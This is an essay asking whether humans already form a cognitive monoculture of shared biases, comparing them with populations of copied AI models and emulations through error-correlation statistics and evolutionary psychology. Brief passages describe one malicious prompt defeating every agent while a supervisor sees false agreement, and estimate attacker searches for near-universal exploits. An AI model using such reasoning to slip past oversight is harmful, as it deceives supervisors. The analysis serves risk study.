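# Whether Humanity Is Already a Cognitive Monoculture of Shared Biases

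## The question and the argument behind it

A cognitive monoculture is a population of minds so alike that if an input makes one fail, it will probably make most of the others fail. "Monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole field planted with a single variety. Writers on artificial intelligence mostly use the term to warn that if a billion copies of one mind worked as clerks and advisers, a trick that fooled one would probably fool them all.

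People who give this warning assume that the humans now doing those jobs differ enough to be safer, but they may not. Every human brain develops to roughly the same plan, and psychologists have found many of the same errors of judgment in every culture they tested. If people already share most of their weaknesses, there is reason to worry either less about a population of copies or more about the present human population.

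The concern about copies is easiest to see in hiring. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, recount the story of Kyle Behm, a job applicant whom one firm after another turned down. Behm eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently picked up on his mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan define algorithmic monoculture as the use of one algorithm for every decision of a certain type, and polyculture as the use of different algorithms for different decisions. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had formalised the general worry in 2021. As *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting, summarises it, institutions that share a model make perfectly correlated errors and lose the benefit of having many decision-makers.

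Such failures may also be hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes how one malicious prompt can make every agent in a system fail at once. The supervisor then sees many confident agents agreeing, as they would if the system were working. In *AI in Government*, the blogger prue applied the phrase "cognitive monoculture" to governments that come to rely on a few AI models, but the idea is not limited to machines.

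Hedden and Raghavan caution against judging algorithmic monoculture by a quick comparison with agriculture. After going through the standard objections, they conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose. The same caution applies to humanity. A conclusion about people requires an argument whose steps can be tested against evidence, not just an agricultural analogy.

### Terms

A *monoculture* of minds can exist without computers. If pupils all learn from a textbook with a misprint, they will give the same wrong answer to an exam question about it, and comparing their answers won't reveal the mistake.

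A *bias* is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard, in a predictable direction. For example, someone who expects every year to finish their tax return in an afternoon, but always needs a weekend, is biased when judged against the time the job takes. If their guesses were too long as often as too short, they would be inaccurate but not biased. The standard has to be stated because a habit that looks like a defect by one standard may be sensible by another.

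An *exploit* is an input that uses a flaw in how a mind works to make it err or act against its interests. A shop uses one when it prints an invented "was $200" beside a price of $90. The false price is the exploit, and it works through a bias in the shopper, whose sense of a fair price rises toward the higher number, so she buys a coat she would otherwise have left. A flawless forged bank statement is not an exploit, because it would mislead even a perfect reasoner who lacked the facts. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's AI model Claude should behave, rules out persuasion techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases", a rule that would be pointless if people had no such weaknesses.

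An *original* is a person or trained AI model that someone copies. An *exact copy* is in the same state as its original. A *diverged copy* has since had different inputs or memories. Two people who open the same chatbot begin with exact copies, and after a message or two each is talking to a diverged copy. Some flaws might persist after copies diverge while others disappear, so it matters which kind of copy a claim is about.

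### Two kinds of copied mind

Many copies of a single AI model now exist. In a 2024 comment that the programmer Simon Willison reposted, Jason Clinton of Anthropic said that tens of thousands of identical servers load one unchanging model file and run exactly the same software. Anthropic says that because Claude operates at such a scale, a single mistake can recur across many conversations and be harder to correct. The company therefore suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, since its answer is more like a policy than an individual choice.

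Adding a second or third model may help less than expected. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different providers pick the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, so counting providers can overstate a system's diversity. It also says that agents that are too alike can react in unison to the same information, pass errors to one another and oversee each other's work poorly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines the problem in hiring, using a simulated labour market in which firms screen résumés with either one model or several.

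Copies of people do not exist. Making them would require brain emulation, which the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* defines as the attempt to replicate a brain's neural dynamics by computer, from perception to decision-making. Emulation requires recordings of the living brain, a map of its structure and an accurate working model. For mice and humans, comprehensive emulation is still at the proof-of-concept stage.

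The largest brain map to date is of a male fruit fly, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced it in September 2026. The map includes more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). A human brain has around 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many, and mapping all their connections is far beyond what is now technically or economically feasible, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*.

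Even a finished map of a brain's connections is not a copy of the brain. The fly map records how many connections run from one neuron to another, but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. Enthusiasts hooked the map up to video games within days of its release, which led the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) to explain in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that scientists expect a human emulation, probably in a few decades. Their confidence rests partly on AI tools, so the date could change.

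Emulations stay in the discussion because they allow a cleaner comparison with humanity than AI models do. An AI model differs from a person in its whole design, so if a population of its copies proves easy to fool, the cause could be either their sameness or their design. A population of identical emulated humans would keep the human design and lose only the differences between people.

Either kind could multiply fast. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it. A few digital minds could therefore multiply exponentially and vastly outnumber humanity in a relatively short time. Their operator could also delete a mind and immediately replace it with a copy of the newest edition, whereas a new human takes nine months to be born and then has to grow up.

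Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy would be a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. *The Pando Problem* raises a similar difficulty about AI. Nobody asks whether a climber's body, mind or motivation reached the summit, because in humans the three come together, whereas in AI systems they are often separate. The argument about monoculture does not require an answer, because the same number of decisions depends on the same flaws whether a billion running instances are a billion minds or one mind in a billion places.

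### The argument and its rival

The case for thinking that copies would be little worse than people has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human minds share one design.
2. A shared design brings shared flaws.
3. Shared flaws let one input defeat most people at once.
4. Humanity has nevertheless survived.
5. So copying minds adds little danger.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) is a well-known defence of Premise 1. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, argues that when many genes must work together to build something complex, nearly every member of a sexually reproducing species ends up with all of them. He concludes that people must be "very nearly clones". He is writing about biology and draws no conclusion about danger. The danger comes from Premises 2 and 3. If everyone has the same machinery, everyone has its defects, and an input that works on one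 person will work on the rest. People reason similarly about computer networks whose machines all run the same software.

Premise 4 is the reassuring one. Wars, cults and financial manias have come and gone without a *total failure*, an event in which one input defeats every member of the population. So a species of near-clones can evidently last, and a population of actual copies would be only a little more uniform.

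But the first three premises equally support a rival conclusion. If one input can defeat most people at once, then humanity is itself in danger, and copying increases the danger by removing whatever differences remain. On this reading, humanity has survived so far by luck or because nobody has yet found the input.

The disagreement is over how much premise 4 can support. A century of traffic over a bridge is good evidence that it can carry similar loads, but much weaker evidence that it can carry heavier ones. People who think that rulers, preachers and advertisers have already tried most of what could work on people will find humanity's record reassuring, while those who expect new media or more skilled persuaders to reach untried inputs will not. As with other extinction risks, the record is also subject to a selection effect, because any species able to look back will find that it survived,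 however large the risk was.

The step to conclusion 5 also requires an unlisted premise, that the remaining differences between people do little to protect them. An input that defeated nineteen people in twenty would make humanity look almost uniform, but it would still leave 400 million of eight billion people unaffected. If the same input defeated one of a set of exact copies, it would defeat them all. How much protection the 400 million provide depends on who they are and whether they can help the others.

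### Common flaws, joint failures and harm

The word "shared" changes meaning between premise 1 and premise 3. People can all have the same flaw and still rarely fail because of it at the same time. Every healthy human eye, for example, has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina. But people who look at a street from different places miss different things, and in someone with two good eyes, each eye sees what falls in the other's blind spot.

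Shared failures also don't determine how much harm follows. Hedden and Raghavan imagine a row of firms that all rank applicants with one algorithm, each hiring the best candidate still available. The first firm's runner-up gets the second firm's job. If the number of jobs and candidates is fixed, as many people go without work as would if every firm used its own algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan find a different objection stronger, that a single algorithm forgoes the "wisdom of crowds", the gain in accuracy that comes from pooling varied judgments. They suggest that a single algorithm combining many different ones might remedy this, though they doubt it is practical.

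Evidence that a bias occurs in every culture does not show that people err together, and even if they do, the result may not be ruinous.

How alike people seem also depends on the comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026), a paper about machine-learning models, traces every claim of monoculture to two choices. One is the null model, the assumption about how much agreement to expect without any special similarity. The other is the population studied, along with the questions put to it. The same applies to claims about people. Humans look virtually identical when compared with all the minds that could exist, but they vary enormously when compared with one another, as a reader objected in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay. The relevant comparison for a decision about copying is the narrow one between people as they are and copies of a few of them.

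### What would test each premise

Genetics and cross-cultural psychology are relevant to premise 1. One early reply to Yudkowsky proposed that several personality types persist side by side, some of them rare, and that how well each does depends on what the others do. If such differences run deep enough, the claim that human minds share "one design" is too strong.

The evidence on premise 2 is the record of biases across cultures, along with how many individuals in each place show the bias, which summaries often omit. A bias can appear on average in every country even if a great many people in each are unaffected. Another comment under the essay raised the possibility that many biases are features that ordinarily work well and are noticed only when they misfire. If so, people could share them with little harm.

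Premise 3 is the most open to challenge, and several kinds of research bear on it. Studies of group judgment measure how strongly people's errors coincide when they face the same question. The history of propaganda shows roughly how far a determined state can move a whole population. A search for inputs that work on nearly everyone, such as illusions or frauds, would show whether exploits with the required reach exist. One reason to doubt the premise, raised in the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, is that people may succeed at hard problems because each thinks slightly differently, which makes it likely that someone will find the answer.

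Nobody disputes premise 4, that humanity has survived. The important question is why. The best evidence comes from populations of crops or people in which differences between members did or did not limit the damage. If such differences protected humanity, then its survival is an argument against copying.

Conclusion 5 and its rival both depend on how copies behave. Researchers can directly observe how often copies of an AI model fail on the same input, and how much mixing different models helps. There are no copies of people to observe, so any estimate has to start from the measured differences between living people and work out what a population would lose without those differences.

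## How to measure whether minds fail together

If each person in the world had a 30% chance of falling for any given trick, independently of everyone else, psychologists would find the weakness in every country they tested and could fairly call it universal. Yet each trick would fail on about 70% of people, and only about one trick in 29 billion would fool everyone in a group of twenty.

Suppose instead that 30% of tricks work on everybody and the rest work on nobody. The average person still falls for 30% of tricks, so a survey's averages would be the same in both cases, even though every successful trick now fools the whole population. To know which case is closer to ours, we need to measure how failures are spread across tricks as well as how common they are.

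### The share affected and how much it varies

The *share affected*, f, is the fraction of a population that a given input defeats. The *mean susceptibility*, p, is the average of f over a stated set of inputs. Suppose the inputs are tricks and p is 0.3. If people fail independently, f is about 0.3 for every trick. If each trick works on everybody or nobody, f is 1 for 30% of the tricks and 0 for the rest. Only the variation in f distinguishes the two cases. f doesn't depend on which people fail, so it is 0.3 whether the same gullible people fall for every trick or different people fall for each one.

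Engineers met this problem in software. To guard against bugs, a manufacturer can have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and act on the majority's output. This works well if the versions fail on different occasions. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) defined f as the share of a hypothetical population of programmers whose programs would fail on a given input. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if f is the same for practically every input.

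Two coins can illustrate how minds come to fail together. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under some conditions and 60% under others, and the two sets of conditions are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails on 26% of tosses (half of 0.4² plus half of 0.6²), rather than the 25% expected if their results were independent. Neither coin affects the other, but they agree more often than independent coins would because they face the same conditions.

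Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the general formula. Pick an input at random, then two people at random from a large population. Each fails with probability f, so both fail with probability f². The average of f² over all inputs is

P(both fail) = p² + Var(f),

where Var(f), the variance of f, measures how widely f spreads around its mean. If people failed independently, the probability would be p² alone, so the variance is exactly the extra joint failure. The extra can be large even when failures are rare. In a toy example that Littlewood and colleagues work through, a program fails on 0.58% of occasions on average, and two programs fail together on 0.37%. Anyone who assumed independence would have expected 0.0034%, about a hundred times less.

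The variance is greatest when every input defeats either everyone or no one. Then f is always 0 or 1, so f² equals f, the average of f² is p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The *error correlation*, ρ, is the actual variance as a fraction of this maximum. In other words,

Var(f) = ρp(1 − p).

The correlation is 0 when the same share of people fail on every input, and 1 when each input causes either everyone or no one to fail. Marking each failure 1 and each success 0, then correlating the marks of two randomly chosen people, gives the same number.

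In a large population, ρ can't fall below 0 because a variance can't be negative, but the correlation between two particular groups can be negative. Littlewood and colleagues describe a model in which teams use different methods and so find different things hard. If what is hard for one team is easy for another, their programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

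Diversity can still be useful when failures are positively correlated. Littlewood and colleagues recount an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, a vote among three versions was on average about ten times as reliable as a single version. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that programs written by AI agents don't fail independently either.

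Both p and ρ depend on the choice of inputs. In the world where every trick fools 30% of people, ρ is 0. If an equal number of feeble tricks that fool nobody are added, p falls to 0.15 and ρ rises to about 0.18, although people are no more alike than before. A figure for ρ therefore means little without a description of the inputs used to calculate it.

### What the size of a group is worth

Adding people to a group makes its average judgment more reliable, but less so if they tend to make the same errors. The group's *effective number* is how many fully independent people it would take to produce an equally reliable average.

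To calculate it, mark each failure 1 and each success 0 again. One person's mark has variance p(1 − p), and the average of m independent marks has variance p(1 − p)/m. If n people's marks have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average has variance p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, because each person's errors overlap with those of the other n − 1. The two variances are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

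With ρ at 0.2, ten people are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. However many people are added, the equivalent number never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that dependent sources are likewise equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine AI models acting as judges and found them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

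By this measure, eight billion people with a correlation of 0.2 amount to five independent minds. The effective number describes how steady a group's average is, so it doesn't prove that humanity is a monoculture, and it can badly mislead when used for anything else. Five independent minds that each failed on 10% of inputs would all fail together on one input in 100,000. A real population with an effective number of five might all fail together far more often, or practically never.

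The effective number doesn't show how often a majority will be right. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared a panel of three leading AI models with a mixed panel of eleven. The three were individually much more accurate, and their majority was right more often (93.3% against 91.5%), even though their effective number was only 1.41, against 3.83 for the eleven.

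### Two populations with the same correlation

If each member of a population fails on 10% of inputs on average, p is 0.1. If the members are exact copies that respond identically, they all fail on the same 10%, and ρ is 1. A population copied from several different originals would fall somewhere between this case and ordinary human variety.

If ρ is 0.2 for people, the variance of f is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.018. The 0.2 is only for illustration, since real values have to come from studies of human judgment. Many patterns of failure have a variance of 0.018, and some are more dangerous than others.

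One possibility is that f varies smoothly. Statisticians often describe quantities between 0 and 1 with a Beta distribution, a family of curves whose shape depends on two numbers. Beta(0.4, 3.6) has the required mean and variance. In this smooth population, most inputs cause few people to fail, and on 29% of inputs, fewer than one person in a hundred fails. More than half of people fail on about 2.3% of inputs, more than 90% fail on about one input in 19,000, and more than 99% fail on only about one in 78 million.

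People might also vary in most respects but share one serious defect. Suppose that one input in 46 (about 2.2%) triggers the defect and makes everybody fail, while each of the other 45 makes 8% of people fail. The mean is (1 + 45 × 0.08)/46, which is 0.1. The variance is (0.9² + 45 × 0.02²)/46, which is 0.018. This population has the same p and ρ as the smooth one, and therefore the same effective number, but everybody in it fails on one input in 46.

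| Population, all with p = 0.1 | ρ | Inputs that defeat more than half | Inputs that defeat more than 90% | Inputs that defeat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent people | 0 | none | none | none |
| Smooth variation | 0.2 | 2.3% | 0.005% | practically none |
| One common defect | 0.2 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Exact copies | 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The correlation alone therefore doesn't determine the risk of total failure. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single coefficient could summarize coincident failures, and based their analysis on the whole distribution of f.

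The two human populations would also be hard to tell apart by studying group decisions. If everyone voted, the majority would be wrong on 2.3% of inputs in one population and 2.2% in the other. They differ in how many people the input leaves unaffected when the majority is wrong. In the smooth population this is nearly always a large minority, and in the other it is nobody.

An attacker makes the difference larger because he can choose his inputs. If he can test them on a small sample before using them on the world, the populations differ in how long he must search. Trying inputs at random, he would need about ten tries to find one that defeats more than 90% of the exact copies, about 46 for the people with a common defect, and about 19,000 for the smooth population. A clever attacker would need fewer, so these figures are better for ranking the populations than for predicting how many tries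 a real attack would take.

Kohli's nine AI judges offer a small test of which pattern is more realistic. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items and right on 290. A Beta distribution with the same average error rate and correlation would give about 47 and 288, so smooth variation fits these judges well. But nine judges are too few to reveal much about the extreme cases. If 95% of all models get an item wrong, all nine members of a panel would get it wrong 63% of the time, so it would often look like an item that every model gets wrong.

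Experiments on people have the same limitation. If a trick fools all 100 participants in a study, the share it would fool in the whole population could easily be as low as 97%, which would leave 240 million people who aren't fooled. Ordinary experiments can find inputs that work on nearly everyone, but they can't show that an input works on everyone, which is a large gap when the question is whether all people would fail together.

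### How much agreement to expect

People can fail together for reasons other than having similar minds. For example, pupils who think very differently will mostly fail an exam question on a subject nobody taught them. A researcher therefore has to choose a null model, a baseline for how much agreement to expect, before treating joint failure as a sign of similarity.

A simple null model predicts agreement from accuracy alone. Two AI models that are each right on 75% of yes-or-no questions should agree on 62.5% of them by chance (0.75² + 0.25²). But suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 95% of them right, while the other half are hard and each gets 55% right. The models are still right 75% of the time overall, and on any given question they still answer independently, but they agree on 70.5% of questions. A researcher who ignored difficulty would report eight percentage points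 of excess agreement between two independent models.

Nathanael Jo, Nikhil Garg and Manish Raghavan tested how much this matters in practice in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They used the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 451 mostly open-weight (downloadable) models to 11,994 harder ones. Earlier studies had found much more agreement in such data than their null models predicted, but those null models accounted only for each AI model's ability and treated all questions as equally difficult. When Jo and his co-authors added a difficulty for each question, estimated with a standard method from educational testing, the excess agreement shrank substantially. For some pairs of models, it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

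The measured correlation between models depends on which other models are in the analysis, so it may be wrong to conclude that they are less alike than people thought. In a further experiment, the researchers kept difficulty in the null model and varied which AI models they compared. They trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees and can be expected to make similar mistakes. The forests seemed uncorrelated when the researchers analysed them alone. As the researchers added other kinds of models, a correlation among the forests appeared, although the forests' answers had not changed. Similarly, OpenAI's language models looked unrelated when analysed by themselves and alike when the analysis included other companies' models.

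This is because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the answers. If every forest misses a question and no other kind of model gets it right, the question looks hard. The data can't distinguish a hard question from an ordinary one that happens to hit a weakness of forests. Shared weaknesses are therefore hard to detect in a uniform group.

Littlewood and colleagues define the difficulty of an input as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For a population of people, that probability is f. In the formula for joint failure, ρ comes entirely from variation in f, so a null model that gives each input its own difficulty can account for everything ρ measures. Only extra similarity within subgroups could remain unexplained. Littlewood and colleagues also point out that difficulty depends on how the programs were developed as well as on the input.

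Jo and his co-authors prove a more general result, their Theorem 1. For any pattern of joint successes and failures in a group, some null model reproduces the pattern exactly while treating every member as independent. They prove it by giving each question a hidden property, the complete list of who will get it right. Anyone who knows the list already knows whether each member will be right, so learning one member's answer can't improve a prediction of another's, which is all independence requires. This null model fits perfectly but is absurd as an explanation.

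So a good fit can't be the only reason for choosing a null model. The authors recommend deciding in advance, on theoretical grounds, which kinds of agreement shouldn't count as evidence of monoculture. They also recommend studying a varied set of models and checking whether the result holds under a different null model. Even so, they couldn't tell whether the 72 models had little monoculture or were too uniform to reveal it. The 451 models grouped by developer rather than by the subjects they were better at, which the authors took as evidence of some real monoculture.

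Hossain and colleagues show how much an error correlation can depend on the group used to measure question difficulty. They found an average error correlation of 0.47 among six leading AI models. Using the same errors, they then adjusted for difficulty in two ways. The correlation stayed at 0.47 when they measured difficulty with a set of weaker models, but fell to 0.28 when they measured it with the leading models themselves.

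### The missing outside group for humanity

Researchers who study AI models can use people as the outside group. Kohli, for example, sorted items by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about them. If this kind of difficulty alone had made the nine AI judges' errors correlate, the correlation would have been about 0.06, but it was 0.39.

Humanity has no outside group to compare itself with. If nearly everyone bet too much on tails after seeing a fair coin land heads five times, an analyst who estimated difficulty from people's own answers would rate the question as hard and find no excess agreement left to explain. The more widely people share a flaw, the more it looks like a feature of the problem. A member of another intelligent species might find the same question trivial and see at once that humans had a defect in common.

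The available substitutes are all partial. Logic and arithmetic can show whether an answer is right, but not how hard it would be for a different kind of mind to find. Other animals can't take most of the tests. AI models can, but they learned largely from human writing and may have picked up the same mistakes. Comparing cultures or age groups can reveal weaknesses that only some people have, but not those that everybody has, which matter most for premise 1's claim of a single human design.

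So a measured correlation among human errors can't establish by itself that a shared design caused them. This is a problem for the step from premise 2 to premise 3, which requires the cause to be shared flaws and not just difficult circumstances. It matters less for estimating danger, because if an input makes 95% of people fail, the same 5% remain whether the cause is their brains or the difficulty of the situation. The right measure of danger is therefore the raw distribution of f, unadjusted for difficulty.

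To choose between people and copies, we need to estimate how often f comes close to 1 among people as they are, and how often a candidate for copying would fail. Here too, we don't need to judge which inputs are hard in themselves, because both populations would face the same inputs.

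## Whether all human minds share one design

The main argument for premise 1, that human minds share one design, rests on genetics and sexual reproduction. Tooby and Cosmides helped found evolutionary psychology, which treats the mind as a set of mechanisms that evolved by natural selection to solve our ancestors' problems. In *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990), they tried to explain how a species could have a single mental design when almost no two of its members have the same genes.

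### The argument from complex adaptation

An *adaptation* is a feature that spread because it helped ancestors or their relatives reproduce. Many adaptations are complex. Eyes, wombs and vision each depend on many parts that are useless without one another, and no single gene could specify them. Tooby and Cosmides say a woman's reproductive system requires thousands of genes acting together.

Sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, because each child gets a random half of each parent's. If some people had the genes for one complex design of mind and others had those for a different one, a child with one parent of each kind would inherit a jumble of both, like a car assembled from the parts of two models. Tooby and Cosmides conclude that a complex adaptation can last only if nearly everyone has all the genes for it.

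Yudkowsky gives a numerical example of this in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. If an adaptation requires six genes, and 10% of people carry each one independently, only one person in a million has all six (0.1⁶). Those few people couldn't reliably pass the adaptation on either. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone has one version of each gene and is equally likely to get it from either parent. A child of one parent with all six genes and another parent chosen at random would have a 55% chance of getting each gene, and less than a 3% chance of getting all six.

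The more genes an adaptation needs, the more common each gene must be for nearly everyone to have the full set. If an adaptation needs a hundred genes and 99% of people carry each, only 37% of people have all hundred. For 99% of people to have them all, about 99.99% must carry each gene.

Yudkowsky overstates one step when he says that if gene B depends on gene A, A must be nearly universal before selection favours B much. A commenter correctly replied that B can spread when only 20% of people have A, provided B does no harm to the rest. But this mostly affects how fast the genes spread. B would start with a fifth of its full advantage, and as it spread it would make A more useful, so both would keep spreading unless something held one of them back.

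Twin studies find that genetic differences account for part of the variation in many psychological traits. Tooby and Cosmides argue that this is compatible with a shared design, using the example of legs. Genes specify that humans have two legs, but genetic differences explain none of the variation in leg number because virtually everyone is born with two. Selection tends to remove variation in the features that matter most, so the differences that remain are a poor guide to how the mind is built.

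Tooby and Cosmides think people's genes vary so much mainly because of parasites. A germ may go through nearly a million generations in one host's lifetime, which gives it time to adapt to that host's chemistry. It can then infect every genetically identical host. Sex protects children by giving them a different mixture of proteins from their parents'. Tooby and Cosmides cite estimates that 85% of human genetic variation occurs within local populations, so a typical town contains most of it.

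If this theory is correct, people already have an evolved defence against one kind of monoculture, but it may not help much against exploits. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house can't move into the others, but a burglar who has learned the floor plan can find his way around all three.

### What a list of universals can show

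If the argument is right, the same mental features should turn up everywhere. The anthropologist Donald Brown compiled a well-known list of features that seem to occur in every society on record. The version published as *Human Universals* (Brown, 2002) includes antonyms, baby talk, beliefs about death and "beliefs, false". Different peoples hold different false beliefs, so a deceiver could not use this universal to find a single story that would work on all of them.

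A feature can also be universal without being part of the mind's design. *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (Brown, 2004) gives three causes of universals. Some are very old and useful inventions, such as cooking, that people carried wherever they settled. Others arise from physical facts. For instance, the word for the pupil of the eye refers to a little person in many unrelated languages, apparently because people everywhere see their own small reflection in other people's eyes. Only the remaining universals, such as emotions and a wariness of snakes, come from the mind itself.

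Many entries describe societies, not individuals. Brown notes that all societies have music and dance, though some people in them do neither. We therefore can't use a list of what every society has to work out what share of people an input would defeat.

Even the claims about societies are provisional. Nobody can examine every society, and Brown admits that most of the sampling has not been rigorous. He wrote that dance was universal, but *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (ASU News, 2025) reports that Kim Hill, an anthropologist who has spent more than 40 years with the Northern Aché of Paraguay, has never seen them dance or sing lullabies. The absence of these customs doesn't show that the Aché lack any ability. In *Human Universals (1991)*, an essay looking back on his book of that name, Brown says he would now reconsider whether the Oedipus complex is universal.

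The list is still evidence for a common design, particularly when the societies that share a trait had no contact. Brown points to film that Australian prospectors shot in the 1930s, when they became the first outsiders to enter a high valley in New Guinea. The prospectors and the valley's inhabitants had much in common that they could hardly have borrowed from each other. These similarities support the idea that people have the same basic emotions, but they can't show how strongly each person feels those emotions or whether a few people lack one.

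### Could there be several designs?

Natural selection doesn't always make one version of a trait universal. Suppose birds hunt moths by looking for whichever colour is most common. Green moths do well while most moths are brown, but as green moths multiply, the birds start looking for green, so both colours persist. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*. Different personality types might persist in the same way. Perhaps cautious and reckless people each do best when their own type is rare.

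Tooby and Cosmides accept that this could happen but deny that each type could have its own large set of genes, because sexual reproduction would break up the sets. Everyone would have to carry the instructions for all the types, with a switch to select one. The sexes develop this way. A gene on the Y chromosome starts male development, but women also carry most of the genes needed to build a male body. The switch can also be environmental, as in ants, where a female's diet determines whether she becomes a worker or a queen.

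This reply weakens the conclusion more than it may seem to, because it shows that people share the instructions for building minds, but an exploit acts on the finished mind. A worker ant and a queen can have the same genes and behave quite differently. The genetic argument allows for any number of switched types, and in some sunfish the males alone come in three. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he says that the sexes are the only exception to psychological unity.

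Whether people have such types is an open question. As evidence, Tooby and Cosmides would want to see several traits varying together in a way that made sense as a strategy, and each type doing better when it was rare. In 1990 they knew of no personality trait that had passed these tests. *Evolution of heritable behavioural differences in a model of social division of labour* reports that biologists still disagree about whether human personality differences are adaptive, and proposes that selection for cooperation could help maintain them.

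If men's and women's minds differed as much as their reproductive organs do, humanity would have two cognitive designs. The psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen has argued for something like this, with a female brain suited to empathy and a male brain suited to analysing systems. The philosopher Ingo Brigandt reviews the evidence in *Human Cognitive Diversity* (2025) and is unconvinced. He cites Rebecca Jordan-Young, who concluded in a 2010 survey of the research that most of the correlations between traits that such theories predict don't exist. He also objects that such research treats the differences among women, or among men, as unimportant. If he is right, sex differences do little to stop the same exploit from working on everyone, and differences between individuals may do more.

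### Missing parts

Mutation constantly damages genes, and selection removes the damage slowly. Tooby and Cosmides suggest imagining that everyone started with the same brain and then received 10,000 microscopic lesions in random places, plus a few larger ones. They think most of the effects are small differences of degree.

But another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people may have so many adaptations that most of us are missing several of the less important ones. If the mind had 300 mechanisms and each was independently broken in 1% of people, the average person would lack three, and only 5% of people would have them all. Each mechanism would be present in 99% of people, so it would look universal in almost any study.

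A missing mental ability can also be hard to notice. Another commenter mentioned an estimate that 2% of people may be unable to recognise faces, and said that many of them hide it by finding other ways to tell people apart. An advertisement that relies on a trusted celebrity's face would not work on someone who couldn't recognise it, even if it worked on everyone else.

Brigandt would object to describing all such people as lacking something. He favours the neurodiversity paradigm, which regards conditions such as autism and ADHD as part of normal human variation, and he rejects the idea of a single standard of mental functioning for the whole species. This disagreement is partly about values, and it doesn't have to be settled to estimate how many people an exploit would work on. Someone whose mind works unusually may be immune to a trick that fools most people, or vulnerable to one that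 most people would see through, whether or not doctors call the difference a disorder.

The philosopher David Buller went further in *Adapting Minds* (2005), where he rejected the idea of a universal human nature. Machery, who defends that idea in *A Plea for Human Nature*, quotes him as saying that it conflicts with a truly evolutionary view of our species. Part of Buller's argument is that a species isn't defined by a trait all its members share, the way gold is defined by the number of protons in its atoms, so there need not be any trait that every human being has. Downes, in *Life After Evolutionary Psychology*, called the book's criticisms "carefully argued and devastating", but Tooby and Cosmides's research centre replied in *What about David Buller's book, Adapting Minds?* that they would seem plausible only to people who didn't know the research.

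Buller's view of species, even if correct, does not weaken the case that humanity is a monoculture. Smallpox could kill people whether or not they shared an essence, and an exploit likewise requires only a common weakness. His other main claim is more relevant: he denies that natural selection shaped the particular mechanisms of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. If so, experience would shape more of the mind, and how alike minds are would depend on how alike people's experiences are. But nearly everyone grows up among faces, falling objects and adults who talk, so experience alone could make minds quite similar.

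### Machinery that people learn

Reading is a complex skill with many parts that depend on one another, but nobody is born with it and many people never acquire it. Such a skill can exist in only some people because a pupil can learn all of it from one teacher, without the reshuffling that breaks up sets of genes. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that his principle doesn't apply to ideas and artefacts, since people can change many parts of a design at once. The argument from complex adaptation therefore can't show that learned ways of thinking are universal.

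How much this matters depends on how much of the mind people learn. Gillian Brown, Thomas Dickins and colleagues describe two views in *Evolutionary accounts of human behavioural diversity* (2011). Many evolutionary psychologists compare the mind to a jukebox. Everyone has the same records, but local conditions determine which ones play, so people in different places behave differently. Researchers who study cultural evolution reply that people also learn entirely new behaviour from one another.

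Joseph Henrich's 2020 book, which Brigandt summarises, is an example of the second view. Henrich argued that the Catholic Church changed how Europeans thought by changing how they married. Over several centuries it banned marriage between close relatives and encouraged couples to set up their own households. This weakened extended families, and people gradually became more individualistic, less conformist and more trusting of strangers. Henrich found that these attitudes are stronger today where the policy lasted longer. He also found a similar pattern within China, where the Church's policy never applied but local conditions weakened family ties in some regions.

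Brigandt considers it debatable whether the Church was the main cause. But if Henrich is even partly right, institutions can change how much people trust strangers, and swindlers rely on that trust. People can also learn to protect themselves, as when someone who has heard about a fraud recognises it on the telephone.

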